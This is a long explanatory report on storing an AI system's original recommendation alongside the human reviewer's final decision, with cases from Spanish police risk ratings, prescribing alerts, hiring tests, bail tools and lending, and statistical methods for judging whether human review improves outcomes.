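# Keeping the AI's Original Recommendation Beside the Human's Final Decision: Records and Measurement in Medicine, Credit, Criminal Justice and AI Law

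## What is a pre-override record, and why does judging human review depend on it?

In hospitals, banks, police stations and courts, computer systems now make recommendations that a person is supposed to check before they take effect. A program marks a scan as suspicious, and a radiologist writes the report. A score puts a loan applicant below the cutoff, and a loan officer decides whether to lend anyway. Some of these systems are large neural networks and others are short questionnaires scored with a points formula, but this report calls them all "AI". A pre-override record is a stored copy of the system's recommendation as it stood before the person accepted or changed it. Without that copy, the file contains only the final decision, and nobody can tell from it whether the human check does any good.

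Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, an officer enters the answers to 35 questions, and the algorithm returns one of five levels, from "negligible" to "extreme". The level helps determine how much protection the police give.

*Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género* (Del Pozo Pérez, 2023) describes a woman who went to the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, to report her husband and ask for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk "low". The officers made no further inquiries and recorded "no apreciado" (no risk found), the bottom level. The judge refused the order and cited the officers' rating among the reasons. A month later, her husband killed her. In September 2020,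 Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her adequately.

If the officers' entry had replaced the algorithm's in the file, the record would show a rating of "no risk found" followed by a killing, and most readers would conclude that the algorithm had failed. The two entries together show that the algorithm had rated her one level higher and that people moved her down. Even both entries don't settle who was at fault. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, describes the same judgment as compensation for a calculation error, while Del Pozo Pérez blames the officers, who left important facts out of the questionnaire: the husband's record of gender violence, the injuries that she had and he did not, the presence of the children, and her allegation of sexual violence. The algorithm computed its "low" rating from incomplete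 answers, which is a reason to keep the inputs as well.

A 2022 killing in Madrid looks almost the same as the earlier case if you see only the final rating and the outcome. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that Lobna Hemid scored "low", and that the police accepted the score and sent her home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. These officers accepted a wrong recommendation, while the officers in the earlier case overrode one and moved the rating in the wrong direction. A ministry trying to prevent another death would respond differently to each error, but it could not tell them apart from the final ratings.

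### The terms

The *AI recommendation* is the score, label, advice or draft text that the system produced before anyone changed it. The *reviewer* is the person with authority to accept or change it, and the *final decision* is whatever took effect after the review. An *override* is a final decision that differs from the recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of reviewed cases that end in one. A *paired record* is a stored entry with both the recommendation and the final decision for the same case. The *outcome* is what happened afterwards, such as whether the patient turned out to have cancer or the borrower repaid the debt. It is usually recorded much later and in a different database, so someone has to link it to the paired record.

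### Why an override rate is not a measure of value

The override rate is a poor sign of whether review is working, although it is the easiest number to calculate from paired records.

A low override rate can mean that reviewers rely too much on the algorithm or that the algorithm is usually right. The BBC cites a 2014 study in which Spanish officers accepted VioGén's rating 95% of the time. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) treats the officers' trust in the score despite warning signs as automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output. (It also says officers can raise the score; in the National Court case they lowered it.) That may well be the right diagnosis, but the override rate would also be 5% if the algorithm were right 95 times in 100 and the officers caught all five mistakes. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests that a rate below 5% may be a sign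 of rubber-stamping, but adds that the AI might just be very accurate. Nobody outside the ministry seems to know which is true of VioGén. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers on how officers use the tool.

High rates are no easier to read, and for these there are good data from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses. The warnings come mostly from fixed rules, but the doctor's position is the same: accept the advice or override it. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. One of the largest, by Nanji and colleagues, covered 157,483 alerts in outpatient care, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts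 in outpatients*. Clinicians went back over overrides and judged them against published guidance. Two kinds of alert had nearly identical override rates:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Per 1,000 alerts: appropriate overrides | Per 1,000 alerts: inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | about 712 | about 62 |
| Kidney function (change the drug or dose) | 78.0% | 12% | about 94 | about 686 |

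Doctors were mostly right to dismiss the allergy warnings and mostly wrong to dismiss the kidney warnings, a difference that the "overridden" column alone doesn't show. "Right" here means that experts reading the chart approved, which is weaker evidence than what happened to the patient. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers kidney alerts from the same health system and years (2009 to 2011) as the Nanji study, so it adds detail but not independent confirmation. Doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts, and experts judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. The doctors who overrode most often were only slightly less likely than the others to do so appropriately.

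The same behaviour can also produce different override rates, depending on how an override is defined. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many doctors changed an order when the alert appeared and then prescribed the original again. The same researchers' earlier study had counted an override only when the doctor left the order unchanged. The later study also counted cases where the doctor wrote an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours, which gave a different rate.

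Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define the effectiveness of human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An override rate measures how often reviewers overrule the AI, not how much harm they prevent. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations track correction rates, but warns that a high rate need not mean good oversight and calls for case reviews as well. That seems right, since a sudden fall in the rate is worth investigating, but the rate cannot show whether reviewers are reducing harm.

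### Two questions about the same review

The value of human review can only be judged against an alternative. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, distinguish three ways of deciding the same cases. *Human-alone* means a person decides without the AI. *AI-alone* means following the AI every time. *Human-with-AI* means a person decides after seeing the AI's advice, which is how most real deployments work.

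Whether the reviewer improved on the AI's advice is a separate question from whether the advice improved the reviewer's decisions. The first question compares the human with AI to the AI alone, and the second compares the human with AI to the human alone. The answer to one can easily be yes while the answer to the other is no. For example, a system might get 90 cases in 100 right, while a doctor gets 70 right unaided and 80 right with the system's help. The advice helped the doctor get ten more cases right, but the doctor's changes to it left ten fewer right than the system would have got alone. A hospital that made only one of these comparisons would see only the gain or only the loss.

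Experiments show a similar pattern on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. The results varied a great deal between experiments, so neither figure predicts much about a particular hospital or court. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone, so most of these experiments could not have shown whether the person improved on the machine.

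A paired record gives direct evidence on only one of the two questions. It preserves the AI's recommendation, so one can compare the reviewer's decisions with those that would have resulted from following the AI every time. It does not show what the reviewer would have decided without the advice, because seeing a recommendation can pull the reviewer's own judgment towards it, an effect called *anchoring*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw a risk score anchored on it without becoming more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew. When a reviewer agrees with the AI, the record looks the same whether the reviewer reached that view independently or was swayed by the recommendation.

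Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a bail tool called the Public Safety Assessment, which scores an arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise. The system computed a recommendation in every case, but the researchers decided at random whether the judge would see it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not. An ordinary log would have contained only the 75.5%, so nobody reading it could have known that most of that agreement would have occurred anyway.

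In the trial, seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Always following it would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw the recommendation.

Those comparisons also had to work around what Ben-Michael and colleagues call the *selective labels* problem, which is that the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved after release on a signed promise. Likewise, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Even when paired records are linked to outcomes, some outcomes are therefore missing, and they are not missing at random because they depend on what the reviewer decided.

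### Managers who overruled a job test

*Discretion in Hiring*, a 2015 working paper by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2018, made early use of records of this kind. It studied 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms bought an online test whose algorithm rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the colour, and their firms encouraged them to use it, but they could still hire whom they liked. The data cover about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the firms introduced the test, and roughly twice as many hires from before.

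The main outcome was how long a new worker stayed. The median was only 99 days, including several weeks of paid training, so early departures cost the firms money. The test had some predictive value. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 11% longer than yellows, and yellows 20% longer than reds.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, so by this measure the advice improved the reviewers' decisions.

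To see whether the managers improved on the advice, Hoffman and colleagues counted "exceptions": hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red while a yellow or green went unhired. For each monthly pool of applicants they calculated

$$\text{exception rate}=\frac{H_Y U_G + H_R\,(U_G+U_Y)}{\text{most exceptions possible in that pool}}$$

where *H* is the number hired, *U* the number left unhired, and the subscript the colour. Say six greens and four yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager takes two greens and one yellow. That yellow passed over four unhired greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring three yellows over six greens would have made 18, so the rate is 4/18, or 22%. As it happens, 22% was also the average across the real pools. Dividing by the maximum matters, since a manager with few green applicants would otherwise look wilful for no reason.

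Managers who overrule the test more often should end up with better hires if they do so only when they know something it missed, and with worse hires if they do so out of bias or misplaced confidence. The hires were in fact worse, and a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time, compared with other managers at the same location. Higher output per hour could have made up for the shorter stays, but the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised it in the roughly one quarter of hires for which they had data.

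The selective labels problem arises here too, since nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The researchers partly addressed it by studying applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who got a job there later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is noisy. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

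This is decent evidence that many overrides did harm, but it doesn't show that the firms should have hired strictly by colour, because it compares managers with different habits that weren't assigned at random. Hoffman and colleagues caution that some managers may have valuable private information and that the result may not apply to more skilled work.

The data also didn't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned the job down looks the same as a manager who ignored the greens. The result held when the researchers kept only the pools with at least as many greens as hires, where that mix-up is less likely. A record of offers would have let them check directly.

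## What has to be recorded, and at what moment?

Every missing field prevents some comparison, as the missing job offers did in the hiring study. The table shows a completed record for an invented case in which software checks a head scan for bleeding and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. The rows are in roughly the order the hospital would save them.

| Field | Sample entry | What goes wrong without it |
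|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Scan 48213 | Nobody can match the recommendation to the diagnosis |
| Inputs | The image files that the software received | Bad data and a bad model look the same |
| Model and threshold version | Model 3.2, flags a bleed at 0.50 or above | A software update can look like a change in the doctors |
| Raw score | 0.58 | A borderline flag looks the same as a confident one |
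| Recommendation | "Bleed suspected", 14:01 | There is nothing to compare the diagnosis with |
| Reviewer | Radiologist R-117 | One careless doctor disappears into the average |
| First judgment | "No bleed", 14:03 | A doctor whom the AI persuaded looks like one who agreed all along |
| Display status | Shown as a text label, without the score | A doctor who never saw the advice seems to have accepted or rejected it |
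| Time shown | 14:04 | Nobody can check that the first judgment came first, or how long the doctor considered the advice |
| Final decision | "Small bleed", signed 14:09 | Nobody can tell whether the review changed anything |
| Stated reason | "Thin bright rim on the left, missed on first look" | Extra information looks the same as a hunch |
| Link to outcome | Follow-up scan 48377, next day: bleed confirmed | The hospital can count overrides but can't tell which were right |

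Timing matters most for the first judgment. If the radiologist can change "no bleed" after seeing the AI's flag, the entry may no longer show what they concluded on their own, so the software has to lock it before displaying any AI output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that writes and tests software, says effective review requires, among other things, that the reviewer make a judgment before seeing the machine's verdict. It suggests tracking the share of decisions where this happens.

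The outcome is recorded last, sometimes years after the decision. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a log format well suited to this delay. The software seals each record cryptographically when the decision is made, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and adds anything learned later as a new entry with the same decision identifier. The original record must still exist when the outcome becomes known, but the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of only six months for keeping logs, and a missed cancer can easily take longer than that to appear.

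The reviewer field can be hard to fill. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging in about 32 hours of work, partly to comply with the AI Act. Its log identified the customer organisation that had used the AI, but not the person there who had checked the result. To record that person, the company would have to change how it identifies users, which might conflict with their privacy.

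### Four grades of record

Few organisations will keep all twelve fields, so it helps to know what can be learned from each level of record-keeping. Determining whether the AI or the human was right also requires linking the record to the outcome.

| Grade | What it holds | The sample case at this grade | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final decision only | Doctor: bleed | How often are final decisions right? |
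| 2 | Recommendation and final decision | AI: bleed. Doctor: bleed | How often do the two differ, and which is right more often? |
| 3 | The same, plus version and display status | As above; the doctor saw model 3.2's flag | How often do reviewers depart from advice they saw, and did that change when the software did? |
| 4 | The same, plus a first judgment | The doctor said "no bleed", saw the flag and changed the diagnosis | How often does the advice change a reviewer's mind, and is the change for the better? |

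At grade 2, the sample case looks like simple agreement, and an analyst would probably conclude that the software added nothing. The analyst can see at grade 4 that the doctor was about to miss a bleed.

Moving from grade 2 to grade 3 takes little effort and is easy to overlook. Someone using a grade 2 record of the Dane County bail trial would count judges as accepting advice they never saw whenever their decisions happened to match it.

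A reviewer's first judgment comes closest to what they would have decided alone, but it isn't quite the same, because someone who knows a second opinion is coming may look less carefully.

Published standards and proposals don't necessarily reach the higher grades. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that OWASP, a software-security organisation, asks for logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the action's details and the decision's outcome. A log could contain all of that and still not show whether the approved action was the one the AI first proposed.

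Solozobov's format has dozens of fields, including the original output, the overriding output and the time between them, but none for whether the output was displayed or for the reviewer's first judgment. It requires the reviewer's identity and reason only when the reviewer overrides the system. A recommendation that a doctor studied for ten minutes and accepted can therefore leave the same record as one that nobody opened. This makes it hard to investigate rubber-stamping, since those cases are recorded as agreements.

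### How the original gets lost

If the recommendation and the decision are stored in the same field, the reviewer's entry replaces the recommendation. Solozobov's format guards against this only in part. Its main output field holds whatever took effect after any override, and the system's original answer gets its own field only if the software registers an override. If a reviewer corrects the value in a way the software doesn't count as an override, the fuller versions of the record would still hold the model's prediction, but the lightest version might not. It would be safer to save the recommendation separately whether or not anyone changes it.

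An AI's draft is lost when the reviewer edits it directly and saves the result. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, warn that edits may survive only as final text, and propose a protocol that stores them as a list of changes. Even that list may not be enough to restore the draft. In their sample record, a reviewer rewrites a paragraph in a reply to a customer, and the list holds only the new wording. The record identifies the draft by a hash, a short code computed from the text, which can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot be used to rebuild the draft. They do tell users to preserve the draft, but an organisation short of storage might be tempted to skip that step.

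*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) shows why running a model again on the case file doesn't recover a lost score. For almost a year, the University of Michigan's hospital ran a model that predicted which patients would catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection. The model ran in *silent mode*, so the system stored its scores without showing them to the staff treating the patients. The researchers later ran the same model for the same patients and dates, using data from the hospital's research database.

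The live and recomputed scores had a correlation of 0.9. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once, but only 20% differed more than 1% of the time. Some information had reached the database late or changed during the patient's stay, and the live system had failed to run on ten days. In 46 of 26,864 hospital stays, the two scores were more than 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The recomputed scores also made the model look slightly better. They ranked an infected patient above an uninfected one 78.3% of the time, against 76.7% for the live scores, though a gap that small could be chance. These differences have little effect on an average, but they matter a great deal when judging whether a particular doctor ignored a warning.

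Those differences arose with an unchanged model. A model can also change over time, and its name doesn't always identify the version used. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on AI classification for public services, repeated some runs about five months later under a model name that wasn't tied to a fixed version, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of their own settings from changes over time. They had also kept the labels and scores for only eight of their 17 original configurations.

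A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows what an analyst can learn from having the original recommendation. Its workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. In the highest-risk cases it also displays a "mandatory" flag, and a worker then needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, had both the scores shown to workers and the scores recalculated afterwards.

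Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool flagged, but only 57% of those that it would not have flagged with the recalculated scores. They seem to have caught some of the errors. If the county had kept only the recalculated scores, a worker who rejected a mistaken flag would appear in the data as someone who had no flag to reject, and the best evidence that human review was working would have vanished. The researchers couldn't have reconstructed it either, because they had no way to reproduce the fault. (The workers had an advantage that not every reviewer has. They could look up the family's history in the county's own records, where the correct information was still available.)

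A recommendation can also be saved intact but be useless because nobody can connect it to a case. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, checks for broken links between inputs and outputs and for logs that don't identify the software version. For health records, HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide from the body that sets standards for exchanging health data, requires a label on any entry that AI produced or altered. The label doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the entry. Details of the model, its inputs and the person who checked the output are optional, so a hospital could follow the guide and still be unable to trace the label back to the AI's original output.

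### Scores, yes-or-no advice and drafted text

When the AI gives a yes-or-no recommendation, an override is easy to spot because the human's decision differs from the AI's recommendation. The raw score is still worth keeping, because overruling a flag scored at 0.51 is a much smaller disagreement than overruling one scored at 0.99.

If a tool gives only a score, there may be no recommendation to override. An Allegheny worker who declined to investigate a case scored 14 hadn't rejected any recommendation. Even a high score on screen didn't show whether the tool had recommended anything. The tool estimated two risks for each child, removal from home and another report to the hotline, and displayed the highest of these scores. But only a removal score of 18 or more triggered the flag, so a displayed 19 could come with or without it. An analyst therefore needs the underlying scores, the cutoff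 and a record of exactly what the worker saw.

Drafted text is the hardest of the three, because almost every reviewer changes something. Changing "left" to "right" in a scan report could affect the patient's treatment, while rewriting a whole paragraph may change only the tone, so counting changed words would rank the less important edit higher. AI-written police reports have the same problem.

Shahid and colleagues propose an optional marker on each override to distinguish rewording from a different decision. They argue that frequent rewording means the system reaches the right decision but expresses it badly, whereas frequent replacement means its decisions are poor, and that the two problems need different fixes. The distinction is useful but depends on who applies it. In their sample record, the reviewer softens the tone of a reply about a damaged order and adds a sentence saying that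 the writer has requested a goodwill credit for the customer. They classify this as the same decision in better words, but requesting money for the customer looks more like a change of substance. If the protocol's designers can classify such an edit as rewording, busy reviewers will too, so an organisation that relies on the marker should have a second person classify a sample of edits without seeing the first person's classification.

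### The interaction-trace schema

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that even good logs of a system's inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work. Article 12 is the part of the AI Act that requires automatic logs. The paper's case is that many serious failures come from confusion between people and systems about who decides and who checks, and it calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap". Its proposed minimum schema records six things:

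- authority transitions, where the power to decide passes from one party to another
- the system's declared role and its observed role
- oversight checkpoints, where a person is supposed to check the work
- repair episodes, where someone notices a misunderstanding or error and tries to fix it
- grounding signals (in the study of conversation, "grounding" means establishing that both sides understand each other)
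- ownership of the final decision

Comparing declared and observed roles is probably the most valuable addition. Suppose a company describes its hiring tool as an adviser, but recruiters never open the applications it ranks lowest. In practice, the tool is rejecting those applicants. A paired record would show recruiters agreeing with every rejection, and only the display status would suggest that nobody had looked at the applications.

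The six items don't include a first judgment, although an oversight checkpoint would be a natural place to store one. The paper illustrates the schema with a synthetic hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The synthetic workflow can show what the fields would capture if people filled them in, but not whether busy recruiters would do so. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot answered the passenger directly, so no reviewer made changes that a log could have preserved.

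## What does comparing recommendations with final decisions show?

Suppose an AI and its reviewer both answer yes or no, and each case has one right answer. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't show which of them is more accurate. When the reviewer overrides the AI, exactly one of them is right. Compared with the AI's recommendations, the final decisions gain one correct answer from each correct override and lose one from each wrong override.

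Let *r* be the override rate and *q* the share of overrides that were right. Then

$$\text{accuracy of final decisions}-\text{accuracy of AI alone}=rq-r(1-q)=r(2q-1)$$

If doctors override 10% of recommendations and 70% of those overrides are right, the final decisions are 4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. If only half the overrides are right, accuracy does not change at any override rate. A hospital can calculate this difference by following up only the overrides. If we take the experts' verdicts on the prescribing alerts described earlier as correct, the formula gives a gain of 65 percentage points for allergy alerts and a loss of 59 for kidney alerts, although the override rates are almost identical.

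Cases where the doctor and the AI agree cancel out only in this comparison. They still matter when deciding whether the hospital should show the advice at all, because in some of them the advice may have led the doctor to abandon the right diagnosis.

With more than two possible answers, as in VioGén's five risk levels, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another. Those overrides don't change overall accuracy either, so the gain in accuracy from review is the share of cases where only the reviewer was right minus the share where only the AI was right.

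The outcome must also depend only on the decision, not on who made it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, draws this condition from the work of Ben-Michael and colleagues. For example, if loan officers phone borrowers who fall behind, a loan that both the officer and the AI would approve may go better than it would have under the AI alone. The cases where the two agree then no longer cancel out of the comparison.

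### A worked example: 1,000 loan applications

Take an invented bank whose AI recommends approving or refusing each application and whose loan officers then decide.

| | Officer approved | Officer refused |
|---|---|---|
| AI said approve | 660 (605 repaid, 55 defaulted) | 40 (outcome unknown) |
| AI said refuse | 80 (64 repaid, 16 defaulted) | 220 (outcome unknown) |

The officers overrode the AI 120 times. In 80 cases they approved applicants against its recommendation, and they were right 64 times and wrong 16 times, a net gain of 48 correct decisions. In the other 40 they refused applicants the AI would have accepted, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

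*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. D'Amour ran into it as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. When the AI and the loan officers disagreed, the company could check who was right only if the AI had been stricter.

The bank in the example also has no repayment outcomes for the 220 applicants whom both the officers and the AI refused, so it can't calculate how accurate either was. It can still compare their accuracy because they agreed on those 220, which leaves the comparison uncertain only for the 40.

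If all 40 would have repaid, the officers made 40 mistakes and their net gain is 48 − 40 = 8 correct decisions. If all 40 would have defaulted, it is 48 + 40 = 88. The net gain is therefore between 8 and 88 per 1,000 applications, so *q* is between 53% and 87%. Statisticians call these worst-case bounds because they come from assuming that all the unseen outcomes went one way, then that they all went the other.

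The officers come out ahead at both ends, but only because this calculation treats a default and a lost good customer as equally bad. Suppose instead that a default costs as much as five good loans earn. The 80 approvals earned 64 and lost 80, a net loss of 16. The 40 refusals saved 200 if everyone would have defaulted and cost 40 if everyone would have repaid. The total is between −56 and +184, so the bank can't tell whether its officers' overrides made or lost money. (The approvals lost money despite being mostly right because, at this cost, a loan pays only if the chance of default is below one in six. One in five of these borrowers defaulted.)

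Ben-Michael and colleagues work out the range of costs over which each way of deciding is better, so they don't have to commit to one cost. In the loan example, overriding the recommendations was certainly better than following them if a default costs less than 1.5 times what a good loan earns. Above that, we can't tell from the log which was better.

D’Amour gives a simple expression for how much the missing outcomes blur the answer:

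$$\text{width of the range}=(1+\ell)\times\text{share of cases the person refused and the AI would approve}$$

Here *ℓ* is the cost of refusing a good applicant divided by the cost of a default. If the two costs are equal, the width is 2 × 4%, or 80 decisions per 1,000, which is the distance from 8 to 88. If *ℓ* is one fifth, the width per 1,000 decisions equals the cost of 48 defaults, or of refusing 240 good applicants, which is the distance from −56 to +184. A bank whose officers seldom refuse applicants the AI recommended approving can therefore get a fairly precise answer from an ordinary log.

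In the Dane County bail trial, the judge saw the tool's recommendation in 948 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues count 162 of these in which the judge released someone on a signed promise although the tool recommended cash bail, and 70 in which the judge required cash bail although the tool recommended release. The 70 correspond to the bank's 40 refusals. The 948 cases alone would give a range about 15 percentage points wide.

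Whether a bail decision was "right" also depends partly on how the word is defined. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have offended after release on a signed promise. Some people would offend under either decision, so cash bail can count as correct without having prevented an offense. A definition that accounted for this would need stronger assumptions.

### Narrowing the range

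To narrow the range, the bank has to assume something about the 40 refused applicants. The table shows how much a few assumptions narrow it.

| Assumption | How many of the 40 would have defaulted | Net correct decisions | Net value, in good loans | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 40 | 8 to 88 | −56 to +184 | |
| They would have defaulted at the same rate as the 660 | About 3 | About 15 | About −36 | Officers knew something that the file doesn't show |
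| They would have defaulted at that rate or a higher one | About 3 to 40 | About 15 to 88 | About −36 to +184 | Officers refused good applicants out of prejudice |
| Officers who would all refuse them are right | 40 | 88 | +184 | The officers share a mistake |
| Another group of officers had comparable applicants | 0 to 30 | 8 to 68 | −56 to +124 | The groups had different kinds of applicants |

Filling in the missing outcomes from similar approved applicants gives a single number, but it assumes that officers had no useful information beyond the file. Whether they had any is much of what the bank wants to find out. D'Amour makes this objection in terms of "intangibles" that affect a person's decision without entering the data. The method can also fail when the file contains everything relevant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard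 corrections for unrepresentative samples often don't work here even then. For example, if officers refuse every applicant with a recent bankruptcy, the bank has no approved applicants like them to learn from.

The same paper proposes learning from the experts in such cases by treating their decision as correct when they consistently make the same one. This is reasonable if the consistency comes from expertise, but if it comes from a shared prejudice, the bank would record the prejudice as good judgment and no one could detect the error from the log.

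The last row of the table relies on differences between officers. Suppose the bank sends another 1,000 applications, chosen at random from the same pool, to a stricter group. The AI again recommends approving 700. These officers approve only 620 of them, of whom 615 repay and 5 default. The original officers approved 660, of whom 605 repaid. Since the two sets of applicants are alike, at least about 615 of the original 700 must have been good borrowers, and the original officers approved only 605 of them. At least ten of their 40 refusals were therefore mistakes, and the top of the range falls from 88 to 68. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that combining the two groups in this way gives the narrowest range possible without further assumptions.

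Lakkaraju and colleagues had earlier used differences between decision-makers in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient officer approves 90 of 100 applicants, and a strict officer approves 80 of a similar 100, 6 of whom default. Contraction starts with the lenient officer's 90 and removes the 10 that the AI scores as riskiest. If 4 of the remaining 80 defaulted, the AI chose better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. The comparison isn't valid if the lenient officer works at a branch with safer customers, and it provides no evidence about applicants the lenient officer refused.

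### Do reviewers know something the algorithm doesn't?

A reviewer can be less accurate than the AI and still have information that it lacks. For example, a doctor may see everything in the patient's file and also talk to the patient, but weigh all of it crudely. An algorithm that uses only the file, but uses it well, may make fewer mistakes. Replacing the doctor would still lose whatever the conversation revealed. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether such extra information exists.

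Write *X* for the inputs available to the algorithm, *Y* for the outcome and *Ŷ* for the person's decision. If the person has nothing to add, then

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

meaning that among cases with the same inputs, the person's decision is unrelated to the outcome. The test looks for evidence against this:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human decisions.
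3. Count the errors in the resulting data, and repeat the whole shuffle many times, for example 1,000.
4. See how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

Suppose a doctor admits one of two patients whose records look the same. If the doctor is only guessing which one needs admission, swapping the two decisions should help as often as it hurts. If the doctor's real decisions turn out better than nearly every version in which such pairs are randomly swapped, the doctor was telling apart patients with matching records.

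Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency rooms with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard formula, rates these patients from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Under guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 are considered safe to send home. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to come back within 30 days.

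| Rule | Patients admitted | Patients in danger who were admitted | Other patients sent home | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

On accuracy alone, the doctors come last. (The most accurate rule would also send home 27% of the patients in danger, so accuracy is a poor guide here in any case.)

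In the test, swapping the doctors' decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home. In the other 2, they had done the reverse. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the split should have been roughly even. None of the 1,000 shuffles plausibly explains a 42-to-2 split.

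Therefore, no algorithm limited to those nine facts could capture everything the doctors knew. The missing information may include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but aren't part of the score.

This test suits paired records well, because anchoring can't produce a positive result. An AI that uses only the recorded inputs gives both patients in a pair the same recommendation, so the AI's influence can't explain why the doctor treated them differently. The test requires a log that contains the inputs and a model that didn't change between the two cases.

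The emergency-room result warrants a little caution. Admission may itself make a procedure more likely, because the patient is already in the hospital when a specialist considers it. If so, admission would predict the outcome even if the emergency doctors were guessing. Alur and colleagues point out that a different doctor usually decides on the procedure and that they tracked patients who were sent home. This reduces the problem, but they still list decisions that affect outcomes as a limitation of the test. Pairing patients from different hospitals could also mislead if one hospital has sicker patients and admits more readily.

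The test is of little use for loans. A pair of cases is informative only if the person decided them differently and both outcomes are known. When a loan officer approves one applicant and refuses the other, we can't observe whether the refused applicant would have repaid. Bail decisions have the same problem.

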